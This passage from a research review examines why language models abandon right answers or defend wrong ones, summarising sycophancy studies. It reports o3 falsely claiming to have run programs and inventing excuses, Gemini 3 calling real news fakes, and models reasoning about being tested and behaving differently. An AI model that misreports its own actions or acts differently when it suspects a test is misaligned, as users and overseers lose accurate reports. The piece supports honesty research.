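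| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came from a user. The argument was the same, so its quality can't explain the difference.

A user who gave no argument could be even more persuasive. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", naming the other model's choice, the models dropped 75.7% of their right answers on average and corrected 92.9% of their wrong ones. This is almost the reverse of ChangeMyView, where people who changed someone's mind tended to begin by conceding something. It is hard to see how a model would learn from human arguments to obey a flat assertion.

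By Lee's formula, such a user lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above about 55%, even though the user always has the right answer when the model is wrong.

### Longer conversations and reasoning models

Even a small chance of giving in adds up over a conversation. If a model has a 10% chance of adopting each wrong suggestion, three suggestions will make it abandon about 27% of its right answers.

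*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with medical questions. Seventeen models first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. The user then suggested the other wrong options one at a time, and each model could keep its answer or switch. On each of three sets of questions, at least 14 of the models were less accurate than when they saw all the options at once.

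GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points on difficult cases from medical journals, compared with 16.8 for the older GPT-4o. But when the right answer was missing from the options and GPT-5.2 had to keep saying "none of the above", its success rate on the same cases was 29.5 points lower than when it saw all the options together. When models abandoned "none of the above", they often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

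Models that reason before answering can check their answer again when challenged, so we might expect them to hold firm. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged the right answers of nine such models over eight rounds. The challenges included insults, appeals to emotion, claims of expertise and suggested wrong answers. The figures below show the share of right answers that each model abandoned at least once, calculated from the researchers' counts.

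| Model | Right answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% |
| Qwen 3 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% |
| Grok 3 | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% |

Most models did better than GPT-4o and usually returned to the right answer after a few rounds. Claude 4.5 was the least stable even though it started with the most right answers, so higher initial accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall, whereas in the FlipFlop experiment, claiming to have a PhD was among the more effective challenges.

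Newer models seem to give in less, but Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their test, like TrussTutor-Bench, can't show whether these models have also become more likely to stick to wrong answers.

What a model knows about the user can also affect how readily it gives in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Kelley and Riedl (2026) found in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that a Qwen model abandoned its side of a debate more often when its opponent's rebuttals drew on personal experience. On factual questions, however, models changed their answers because they were challenged, and describing the challenger added little effect.

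### When a model gives in because it isn't sure

Some of this yielding is reasonable rather than flattering. A model that has guessed an answer has good reason to reconsider when someone disagrees, just as a person does.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (*It's Not Always Sycophancy*, 2026) estimated how sure a model was by asking it each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They counted it as certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often the models switched on questions about economics and medical diagnosis.

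| Model | Economics: certain | Economics: uncertain | Diagnosis: certain | Diagnosis: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.5% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
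| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |

Uncertainty matters, but it explains only a small part of the switching in this experiment. On the diagnosis questions, the models switched answers 31.3% of the time on average, and excluding every uncertain answer lowered this only to 29.0%. The researchers call the remaining switching pure sycophancy.

Some of the yielding that looks like sycophancy could come from a lack of knowledge. Post-training pushes the probability of a model's most common answer towards 100%, so a model can give the same answer 100 times without good grounds for it. Sycophancy and lack of knowledge can also reinforce each other, because RLHF amplifies agreement most where the model was divided to begin with.

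### An apology is not a correction

A chatbot can apologise without changing its answer, though a user may assume from the apology that it has found a mistake. In the FlipFlop experiment, Command XL apologised in 43% of conversations but changed only 14.7% of its answers, whereas Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% and changed 56.5%. In Lee's later test, OLMo-2 7B usually opened with a concession and then kept its answer.

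A model can also apologise for a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user expressed doubt, GPT-4 apologised, named India instead and attributed this to data from the UN's food agency.

Snowballing may help explain such replies. If the model's first words are "I apologize for the error", it has admitted a mistake before checking for one. The most natural continuation is a different answer and a reason for it. The model would then change its answer because it had apologized, without having found an error.

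Kim and Khashabi noticed that the newer models they tested seldom apologised when they gave in. Instead, the models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. This may make it harder for a user to notice that the model has merely given in.

### How one model can do both

A model can both defend wrong answers and abandon right ones, because whether it gives in depends on how strongly it favours an answer and how forcefully the user challenges it. Neither tendency requires the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

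Suppose that training has left a model 95% confident in a false belief but only 60% confident in the right answer to another question. Suppose also that the same objection from a user lowers the log-odds of either answer by 2. The model's confidence in the false belief falls to 72%, so it will probably keep it. Its confidence in the right answer falls to 17%, so it will probably drop it.

The numbers are invented, but experiments have found behavior similar to both halves of the example. Tran found errors that persisted when the question was repeated, even in a new chat, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave far too much weight to opposing advice. The content of the challenge also matters, because a request to answer again gives the model little reason to change its answer, whereas "The answer should be C" gives it a specific alternative.

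Training a model to defer less would make it keep more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. To drop only the wrong ones, it has to respond to something that differs between the two, such as the evidence in the user's message or the result of checking its own work.

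## Can a model double down for reasons other than imitation?

A model can defend an error without having learned to do so from human arguments. It may lack the information needed to correct the error, or training may have made it less likely to accept what it is told or rewarded it for claiming to have done things it had not. Two cases from 2025 raise these possibilities. Google's Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025, and OpenAI's o3 insisted that it had run computer programs, though it could not run any.

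### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy got early access to Gemini 3 and tried it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model responded as if it were still 2024. He wrote that when he told it the date, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that he showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model replied that he was uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

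Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the same news, wrote "My internal clock was wrong," and apologised for "gaslighting" him. Bing's chatbot could search the web throughout its argument about the year, but it never conceded.

The false belief itself was a stored error. Gemini 3's pretraining text ran only through 2024, so in almost all of it the present year is 2024 or earlier.

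But a stored error doesn't explain the accusations, because a model can hold the same false belief without defending it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the earlier Gemini 2.5 describes noticing in April 2025 that its reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user asked the model what day it thought it was, it replied "You are absolutely right!" and apologised, then wrote that April 2025 was "only about a year from now". It repeated the error but didn't argue, perhaps because the user had asked a question and not told it the date.

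### How much distrust is reasonable?

A language model has no clock, so it has to guess the date unless its input contains it, and a user's word may be the only evidence it gets. Users try to trick chatbots, as Marvin von Hagen did to extract Bing's instructions, and anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a news page. Some doubt about Karpathy's images was therefore reasonable.

Bayes' rule limits how much of that doubt is reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every user who mentions the year says 2025 when it is 2025, and that one in 50 says 2025 as a joke or a test when it is still 2024. The user's statement is then 50 times as likely if it is true. A model that started out 10% sure that 2025 had arrived should become about 85% sure. It should remain below 50% only if it started below about 2%.

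No model in Gemini 3's position should start with a probability that low. Developers release a model months after its training text ends, and people then use it for months or years. A model whose text runs to the end of 2024 can't be in use before 2025. So Gemini 3's main fault was being too certain about the date, and a model could correct that without becoming more trusting of users.

Gemini 3's handling of the evidence also went beyond reasonable distrust. With each new article and image, the supposed hoax had to become more elaborate, which should have made it less believable. The model also invented evidence for its side by claiming to find specific signs of forgery in genuine images, when it could have said only that it couldn't verify them. A cautious reply would have been that its training text ended in 2024 and that Karpathy was probably right.

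Karpathy thought he might have been given an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had an apparently official source that contradicted him, which could partly excuse its response.

### What happens when the model has the date

If Gemini 3 argued only because it lacked information, supplying the date in the system prompt should end the dispute, whereas a model that had learned to resist contradiction should sometimes keep arguing even with the date. Users who ran informal versions of this test found that the date alone did not remove the model's suspicion.

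Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue about recent events. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the summary of the model's reasoning that Google shows to users treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed. The model then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 about current events, with the date in the prompt and search results available. The model almost always reached a reasonable answer. But in its reasoning it called news reports "alternate reality or satire", and on one question it took the date in the prompt as a sign that it was being tested.

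Having the date seems to have changed what Gemini told users more than how it reasoned. These reports come from people who noticed something odd and posted about it, so they can't show how common the problem was. They also suggest that turning on search didn't generally end the model's disbelief, since other users saw it doubt search results too.

In Karpathy's chat, the model did not accept the search results he pasted in, but it accepted such results when they came through its own tool. This is reasonable up to a point, because a user can forge a screenshot more easily than a tool's output. A sharper test would be to give a model exactly the same text either as a user's message or as a tool's output. If only the tool's output convinced it, the cause would be distrust of users. If neither did, the stored belief would be the better explanation. Karpathy's chat is one uncontrolled trial of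 this, and the results he pasted may have differed from those the tool returned.

### Suspicion of being tested

Blair speculated that Google had trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it had come to expect them everywhere. After a casual coding task, she asked the model how likely it was that the conversation was an evaluation, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. Her question introduced the idea of an evaluation, so these answers are weaker evidence than the model's unprompted reasoning about her newsletter.

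A model might learn to suspect that it is being tested from reinforcement learning. Most of its inputs at that stage are graded tasks, and working out what the grader rewards can raise its score. The suspicion would often mislead the model afterwards, when most messages come from people with real questions. For example, it would mistake a question about this week's news for a puzzle about an imaginary future.

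OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that this kind of reasoning grew during training. It examined copies of o3 saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On a set of tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of replies whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that kind. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero. All the copies had the same pretraining text, so a change in that text can't explain the rise.

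This makes Blair's theory more believable but doesn't confirm it for Gemini. o3 was right when it suspected a test, whereas Gemini mistook real requests for tests. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. OpenAI also didn't examine whether a suspicious model is more likely to reject a user's correction.

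Imitation could still play a part, because the web contains many stories about machines in simulated worlds and much discussion of how researchers test AI. Comparing a base model with its finished version would help separate imitation from the effects of later training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this design to the open model Olmo 3, following it from the base model through three later stages. Across six finished models, a probe given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt would also rank them correctly more than 70% of the time. But a model can represent a prompt as a likely test without treating the user's claims as false. Testing for that disbelief would still require giving each version of Olmo 3 a date after its training text ends, contradicting it when it objects, and counting the accusations of trickery.

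### The programs o3 never ran

The second case concerns a model's false claims about its own actions. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Chowdhury et al., April 2025), from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, reports tests of an early version of o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code, and it made up elaborate justifications when questioned.

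In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number with 512 digits. o3 supplied a number and said it had checked it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The user then asked for the real prime, and o3 said it no longer had the number. Both excuses allowed o3 to keep claiming that it had used a program.

The excuses were like those a person would make. Marks and colleagues cite conversations in which o3 said it had used its own MacBook Pro. In one, it said it had miscopied a number that wrapped onto another line of the screen, although a language model has no screen.

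Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations, some with human testers and some with another AI system that tried to draw out false claims. The researchers used software to search the transcripts for patterns. They also found the behaviour in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which were more likely than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, to falsely claim they had used a code tool. Because the testers were looking for false claims, the results are weak evidence about everyday use.

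OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had finished tasks that it hadn't. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, a program that monitored o3's reasoning flagged about 4.8% of its responses as deceptive. On OpenAI's validation data, 81% of such flags were correct. The deceptive category is broad and includes minor cases, so false claims about running code must be rarer than 4.8%.

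Transluce proposed several causes, some of which apply to any chatbot. Raters can't check what a model says it did, and a question such as "How did you run that?" may lead it to say that it ran something. A model that learned to use tools in training may also act as if it still has them when it doesn't. The researchers also thought rewards for final answers and the loss of earlier reasoning might explain why the reasoning models were worse.

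### Rewards for the final answer

If a grader checks only whether the answer is right, it won't penalize a false statement about how the model got it. Pretending to run code may even help, because a model that writes out a program and imagines its output line by line could reach the right number more often than one that guesses outright. Training would then reinforce this pretense, as well as guessing, which such rewards are known to encourage.

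To test this, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards or procedures and compare the copies' false claims. The copies share their pretraining, so imitation of human text can't account for a difference between them. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote questions that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village, and withheld the tool. An honest model should say that it can't answer. Another language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

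The researchers began with Qwen2.5-7B, already post-trained as an assistant, and trained two copies with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before using a tool.

| Version | Invented or misused a tool: none available | Invented or misused a tool: only an irrelevant one available | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
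| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

When the researchers trained the model only on school math problems, which involve no tools, it also invented tools more often as training went on. This increase evidently didn't come from tool tasks teaching the model to use tools too eagerly.

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than reinforcement learning in general. The table fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The copy that reasoned also improved four times as much on its training task, so training may have changed it more in every respect. The researchers also compared models with reasoning switched on and off. In Qwen3-8B, switching it on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available and from 36.2% to 56.8% when only an irrelevant one was. Because the same trained model was used in both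 settings, these increases show some effect of reasoning, though a much smaller one than in the table.

This is the best evidence that later training can cause a model to make things up about its actions. It isn't direct evidence about doubling down, because nobody challenged the models' answers. The next step would be to object when a model falsely claims to have looked up the time, and see whether it defends the claim.

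OpenAI ran a rough version of the same test by changing what it rewarded. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting this. The table compares how often the two models gave deceptive replies.

| Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an impassable obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
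| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

In the conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, less than half o3's rate. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions, where o3 recognised 44% of the cases in which it should not answer and GPT-5 53%. The three obstacles in the table closely resemble the impossible tasks OpenAI used in training, so GPT-5 may have learned to admit particular kinds of failure more than to be candid in general.

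The fall in false claims shows that rewards can reduce them, but it doesn't establish what caused them in the first place. Rewarding honesty would probably help even if o3 had learned to bluff from people, and the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI writes that a model may learn some deception from pretraining text and some from reinforcement learning, where it can get a high reward by tricking a fallible grader.

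Models other than o3 have also made such claims. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that hid failures and reported operations they had not performed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the deception tests from GPT-5's card and adds two behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and separately counts the cases where it acts on that reasoning and undermines the test.

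### Reasoning that disappears between turns

A reasoning model writes long notes before each reply. In the chats that Transluce studied, those notes were no longer in the input when the user sent the next message. So when a user asked o3 how it had found its prime, the input contained the number but no record of how o3 got it. The true answer would have been that it didn't know. Instead, o3 described how someone might plausibly have found a prime, which for most people involves using a computer.

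People usually remember roughly what they did a minute ago, so they hardly ever write "I have no record of how I got this number." That would be the true answer for a model whose notes are missing, but the model would have a strong habit, learned from human text, of answering as a person would and describing how it got the number. In that case, losing the notes and imitating people would be two parts of one explanation for why the model doubles down.

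Researchers can test whether missing reasoning is the cause by keeping the earlier reasoning in the input and asking the same question. If the model then describes what it really did instead of still claiming to have used a laptop, the missing reasoning was the cause. Missing reasoning also can't explain a false claim made in the same reply as the answer, because the model still has its reasoning at that point.

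Researchers have built the setup for this test but used it to measure task success. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models through conversations of two to eight turns that required tools. In one condition the input kept all the earlier reasoning, and in another the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the actions and their results. Deleting it changed the success rate by amounts ranging from a loss of 51.3 percentage points for one model to a gain of 3.9 for another. A program checked whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers did not ask the models to explain how they had reached their answers.

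These results show that some models depend heavily on their old reasoning and others hardly at all. If losing that reasoning causes models to invent explanations, we might expect the dependent models to invent more of them, which the same setup could test. The answer would matter for current products because companies handle old reasoning differently. According to Li, Jia and colleagues, OpenAI recommends that developers carry it forward from turn to turn, while DeepSeek advises discarding it.

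### Asking a base model about its laptop

Marks and colleagues interpret o3's claim to have a MacBook as a sign of imitation, since pretraining text is full of people who own laptops. Reinforcement learning seems unlikely to have rewarded a story about miscopying a number from a screen. But it could explain why o3 first claimed to have run a program, while imitation of human text explains the details o3 gave when a user asked for them.

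An experimenter could separate the claim from the details with models whose developers have released every stage of training, such as Olmo 3. Each version would receive the same short conversation, in which the assistant gives a wrong number and says it checked the number with a program. The user then says the number is wrong and asks what happened. If the base model also gave a copying mistake on its laptop as the excuse, the excuse would come from pretraining. If such excuses appeared only after reinforcement learning, rewards would be the better explanation. Repeating the test without the claim about the program would show which versions make that claim unprompted.

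None of these studies of false claims has made that comparison. Yin and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and OpenAI has not released o3's base model.

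## How can a model be trained to keep right answers and drop wrong ones?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 of them right, and a user then challenges every answer. If the model never changes an answer, it still has 80 right. If it drops half its answers, right and wrong alike, it keeps only 40 right ones. Even if it replaces the 10 wrong answers it dropped with right ones, it ends with 50. If it instead corrects 12 of its 20 errors and loses 8 right answers, it ends with 84.

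| Response to the challenges | Right answers kept (of 80) | Errors corrected (of 20) | Right answers at the end | Score on a test of right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Drops half of all answers | 40 | at most 10 | at most 50 | 50% |
| Corrects most errors, loses a few right answers | 72 | 12 | 84 | 90% |

Most studies of sycophancy report only the kind of score in the last column. The model that never changes its answer has the best such score of the three, although the third model ends with more right answers. Training only for that score therefore rewards a model for keeping its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

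Such training can help or harm, depending on where the model starts. If it halved both kinds of change, the model that dropped half of its answers would end with up to 65 right instead of 50. The third model would lose 4 right answers and correct 6 errors, so it would end with 82 instead of 84.

How firm a model should be also depends on how accurate it is. By Lee's formula, a challenge helps the third model only if fewer than about 86% of its first answers are right, so the same readiness to reconsider helps less and eventually hurts as models improve.

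### Teaching a model to hold its ground

In 2023, Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on synthetic examples in which the correct reply stays the same whatever the user thinks. A model can learn from such examples that users' opinions carry no information, although in real conversations they are often informative, particularly when the model is wrong.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models trained on anti-sycophancy examples respond to valid corrections. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, a simulated user suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". The trained models accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections.

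Prompting the models to reason step by step had the opposite fault. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of the valid corrections but remained sycophantic, apparently because its reasoning tended to justify whatever the user had suggested. The paper's own method, which applies reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning, made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions, and they still accepted many valid corrections: 64.8% for Mistral, 72.1% for Llama 2 and 79.6% for Qwen.

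A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell right corrections from wrong ones, because a model that agreed with everyone would have scored 100%. The simulated user gave no evidence, so a model could accept the correction for a good reason only if it could identify the answer as right once it saw it.

### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal argued in 2024 that a model should learn to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion at the same time. They had models argue with one another and used the dialogues to build pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply was to accept the other model's argument in some pairs and to reject it in others. Models trained on only one kind of pair did poorly on the other, and models trained on both kinds had the best overall results.

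In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in more detail on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers when challenged, averaged over four sets of questions, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers after reading the note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% of its right answers and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones.

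The researchers then trained models with several versions of direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. One version taught a model only to keep right answers under pressure. Another also included examples of updating on evidence. The table shows how the rates changed for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Firmness only: right answers lost | Firmness only: errors corrected | Both: right answers lost | Both: errors corrected |
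|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking factual claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training for firmness saved many right answers, but the third row shows that it also made the model far less likely to correct an error when given the evidence. Training on both kinds of example removed that side effect, though on numerical problems it made the model give up more right answers than before.

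The trade-off is common but not universal. Training for firmness worked as intended in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues count nine of those 12 as becoming worse at updating, though some of the losses were only a few points. All four failures involved Qwen3-8B, which gave up more right answers after the training, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. It had rarely given way before the training, and the researchers built the training pairs from each model's own behaviour, so perhaps it had little to learn from. The combined training improved both abilities in nine of the 16 combinations.

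Every note in this experiment supported the correct answer. A model could therefore have done well by learning to believe notes and ignore opinions, without judging whether each note was relevant and true. Tran's results suggest this is a danger, because sentences that didn't contain the answer led his models to abandon many right answers. A fuller test would include notes that are irrelevant or false.

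The proportion of wrong first answers in the training examples also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns to drop 30% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones. If half of the first answers in training are wrong, this habit raises the number of right answers from 50 to 65 in every 100. But if users ask questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, the same habit lowers the number from 80 to 68.

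### Why firmness and correction are hard to separate

Giving in and correcting an error may rely on many of the same parts of a model. Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap between the parts of each network that contributed most to the two behaviours. The directions for steering the behaviours were also partly aligned, so steering a model away from giving in tended to steer it away from correcting errors too. Removing the shared part of the directions before steering made the results slightly more selective on questions about common misconceptions, but only in some models.

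Lee got a similar result with Qwen3-4B. One steering setting cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of errors the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. In effect, the model almost stopped changing its answers, and its accuracy stayed the same.

An obvious improvement is to steer a model towards firmness only when its first answer is right, but much of the difficulty lies in telling which answers are right. Lee tried this with a classifier that estimated whether the first answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rank the right one higher about 81% of the time. Using it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9.

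Reasoning seems to help a model keep right answers and drop wrong ones. Lee took questions a model had got wrong and trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity just after the challenge, whether it would keep or correct its answer. He then applied the probe to questions the model had got right. If the same tendency to change answers caused both behaviours, the probe should also predict which right answers the model would drop. It did so in all three models he tested when replies were cut short, and it improved on a prediction from the model's initial confidence alone. The probe added nothing to that prediction when replies could run to 1,024 tokens.

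The probe used activity from before the reply began, which was the same whatever the length limit, so the difference must come from what the model wrote in its reply. On a set of school science questions, longer replies raised the share of errors that Qwen3-4B corrected from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers it dropped stayed at 3.6%. Lee's steering experiment with that model allowed no reasoning, so it may make the trade-off look worse than it is for a model that can think before answering. These were small models facing one bare challenge to multiple-choice answers, and larger models may differ.

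*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests why the two behaviours would be related. Language models generally revise their answers in response to the conversation, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. On this view, sycophancy about facts means revising an answer more than the user's claim justifies. Bayes' rule would give the right amount of revision if we knew the model's initial confidence and the user's reliability, but in an ordinary chat we usually know neither. The paper says that reducing sycophancy without losing useful updating "remains an open goal".

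### Changing the pretraining text

If models learn from human text how to argue, developers could also change that text by removing some of the quarrels or adding descriptions of AI systems that respond well to correction.

Marks and colleagues favour adding positive AI characters to the training data. Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone can change how a model acts. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. It then added the annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

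A model trained on many descriptions of an assistant rechecking its work after a challenge might begin to do the same. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that including more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems in the pretraining text led to a better-behaved assistant. But that result concerns good and bad behaviour generally, and it may not carry over to disputes about facts. Testing this would require challenging the finished model on both its right and wrong answers.

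The added stories would also need balance. In fiction, a machine that insists it is right while everyone doubts it often turns out to be right, because that makes a better plot. Training on many such stories could make a model more stubborn, while training on stories of machines that accept every correction could make it more sycophantic.

The persona account implies that rewarding a model in post-training for brushing off objections could make it stubborn in general. Examples that show the assistant checking its work and then explaining why it is keeping its answer are a much better fit for a careful character. These implications need testing.

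A crude filter that removes quarrels from the training data would also remove examples of the behaviour developers want, because forum threads in which people refuse to concede also contain evidence, good arguments and the occasional concession. A model trained on few arguments may also be worse at helping someone write one, or at recognising when a user is getting angry. And the filter wouldn't prevent false beliefs or attachment to earlier answers, which a model can learn from other text.

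A gentler option is to change the proportion of concessions in the training text. In the earlier invented example, a correction persuaded half of the people who received it, but only 10 of the 50 written replies were concessions. Including each concession four times would make concessions as common as the other replies. This corrects for the people who leave without writing anything, but the model may memorise the repeated posts.

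Properly testing any change to pretraining takes a lot of compute, because a fair comparison requires training at least two models from scratch. Repeating post-training takes much less. Mid-training is a possible compromise, although by then the model has learned from trillions of tokens of human writing.

### Written rules

The companies also write down how they want their models to behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for uncertainty that matches the evidence. A model that followed either document wouldn't drop a right answer because someone was annoyed, and one that followed Anthropic's also wouldn't defend a wrong answer with more certainty than the evidence supports.

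Such rules work only if a model follows them, and putting one in the prompt may do very little. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, the instruction had no measurable effect. The share of right answers the model dropped went from 7.9% to 7.3%, and the share of errors it corrected went from 13.4% to 14.2%. This test used a small model and a single instruction, so it is weak evidence about a large model trained with a whole document of rules.

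Claude's constitution also calls for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). That consistency directly affects how far to trust test results, including those for sycophancy.

### How recent models behave when challenged

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a sign of overcorrection. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, sycophancy had "markedly improved", but "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user, had become slightly more common. This measure concerns tone, so it doesn't show whether the model also rejected more valid corrections, since a dismissive model can still fix its mistake.

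Awareness of being tested complicates such results for the newest Claude models. Anthropic's auditors examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card, which also covers Claude Fable 5.2, gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. An audit would underestimate how often a model gives in to ordinary users if the model holds firm more often when it suspects a test, and overestimate it if the model defers more when it suspects one.

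OpenAI's recent system cards include tests of a related problem, whether a model is honest about a failed task. The GPT-6 Astra card describes tests for deceptive interactions with users, including one with a broken search tool, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, has a section on "Blocker Deception". This kind of honesty is close to admitting an error, but it is a different ability, because a model could report every broken tool and still defend a wrong answer that it had no reason to doubt.

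In independent tests, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 switched to a wrong suggestion on 7.1% of economics questions, 11.5% of medical treatment questions, 17.1% of diagnosis questions and 20.4% of business questions, counting certain and uncertain answers together. It switched more often when the suggestion was more plausible. These figures overstate how often the model gave up a right answer, because they include switches from one wrong answer to another. Since the suggestions were always wrong, the tests also can't show whether GPT-5.4 would accept a correct one.

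*TrussTutor-Bench* measured how often models failed to uphold students' correct engineering solutions when the students insisted they were wrong. Suppose each model dropped its own right answers at that rate when challenged, and corrected all of its errors. By Lee's formula, a challenge would then lower the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna if more than about 81% of its first answers were right. The limit would be about 93% for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed to uphold the students' work in only 7.5% of cases, and 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three limits would be lower if the models corrected only some of their errors, which is more realistic.

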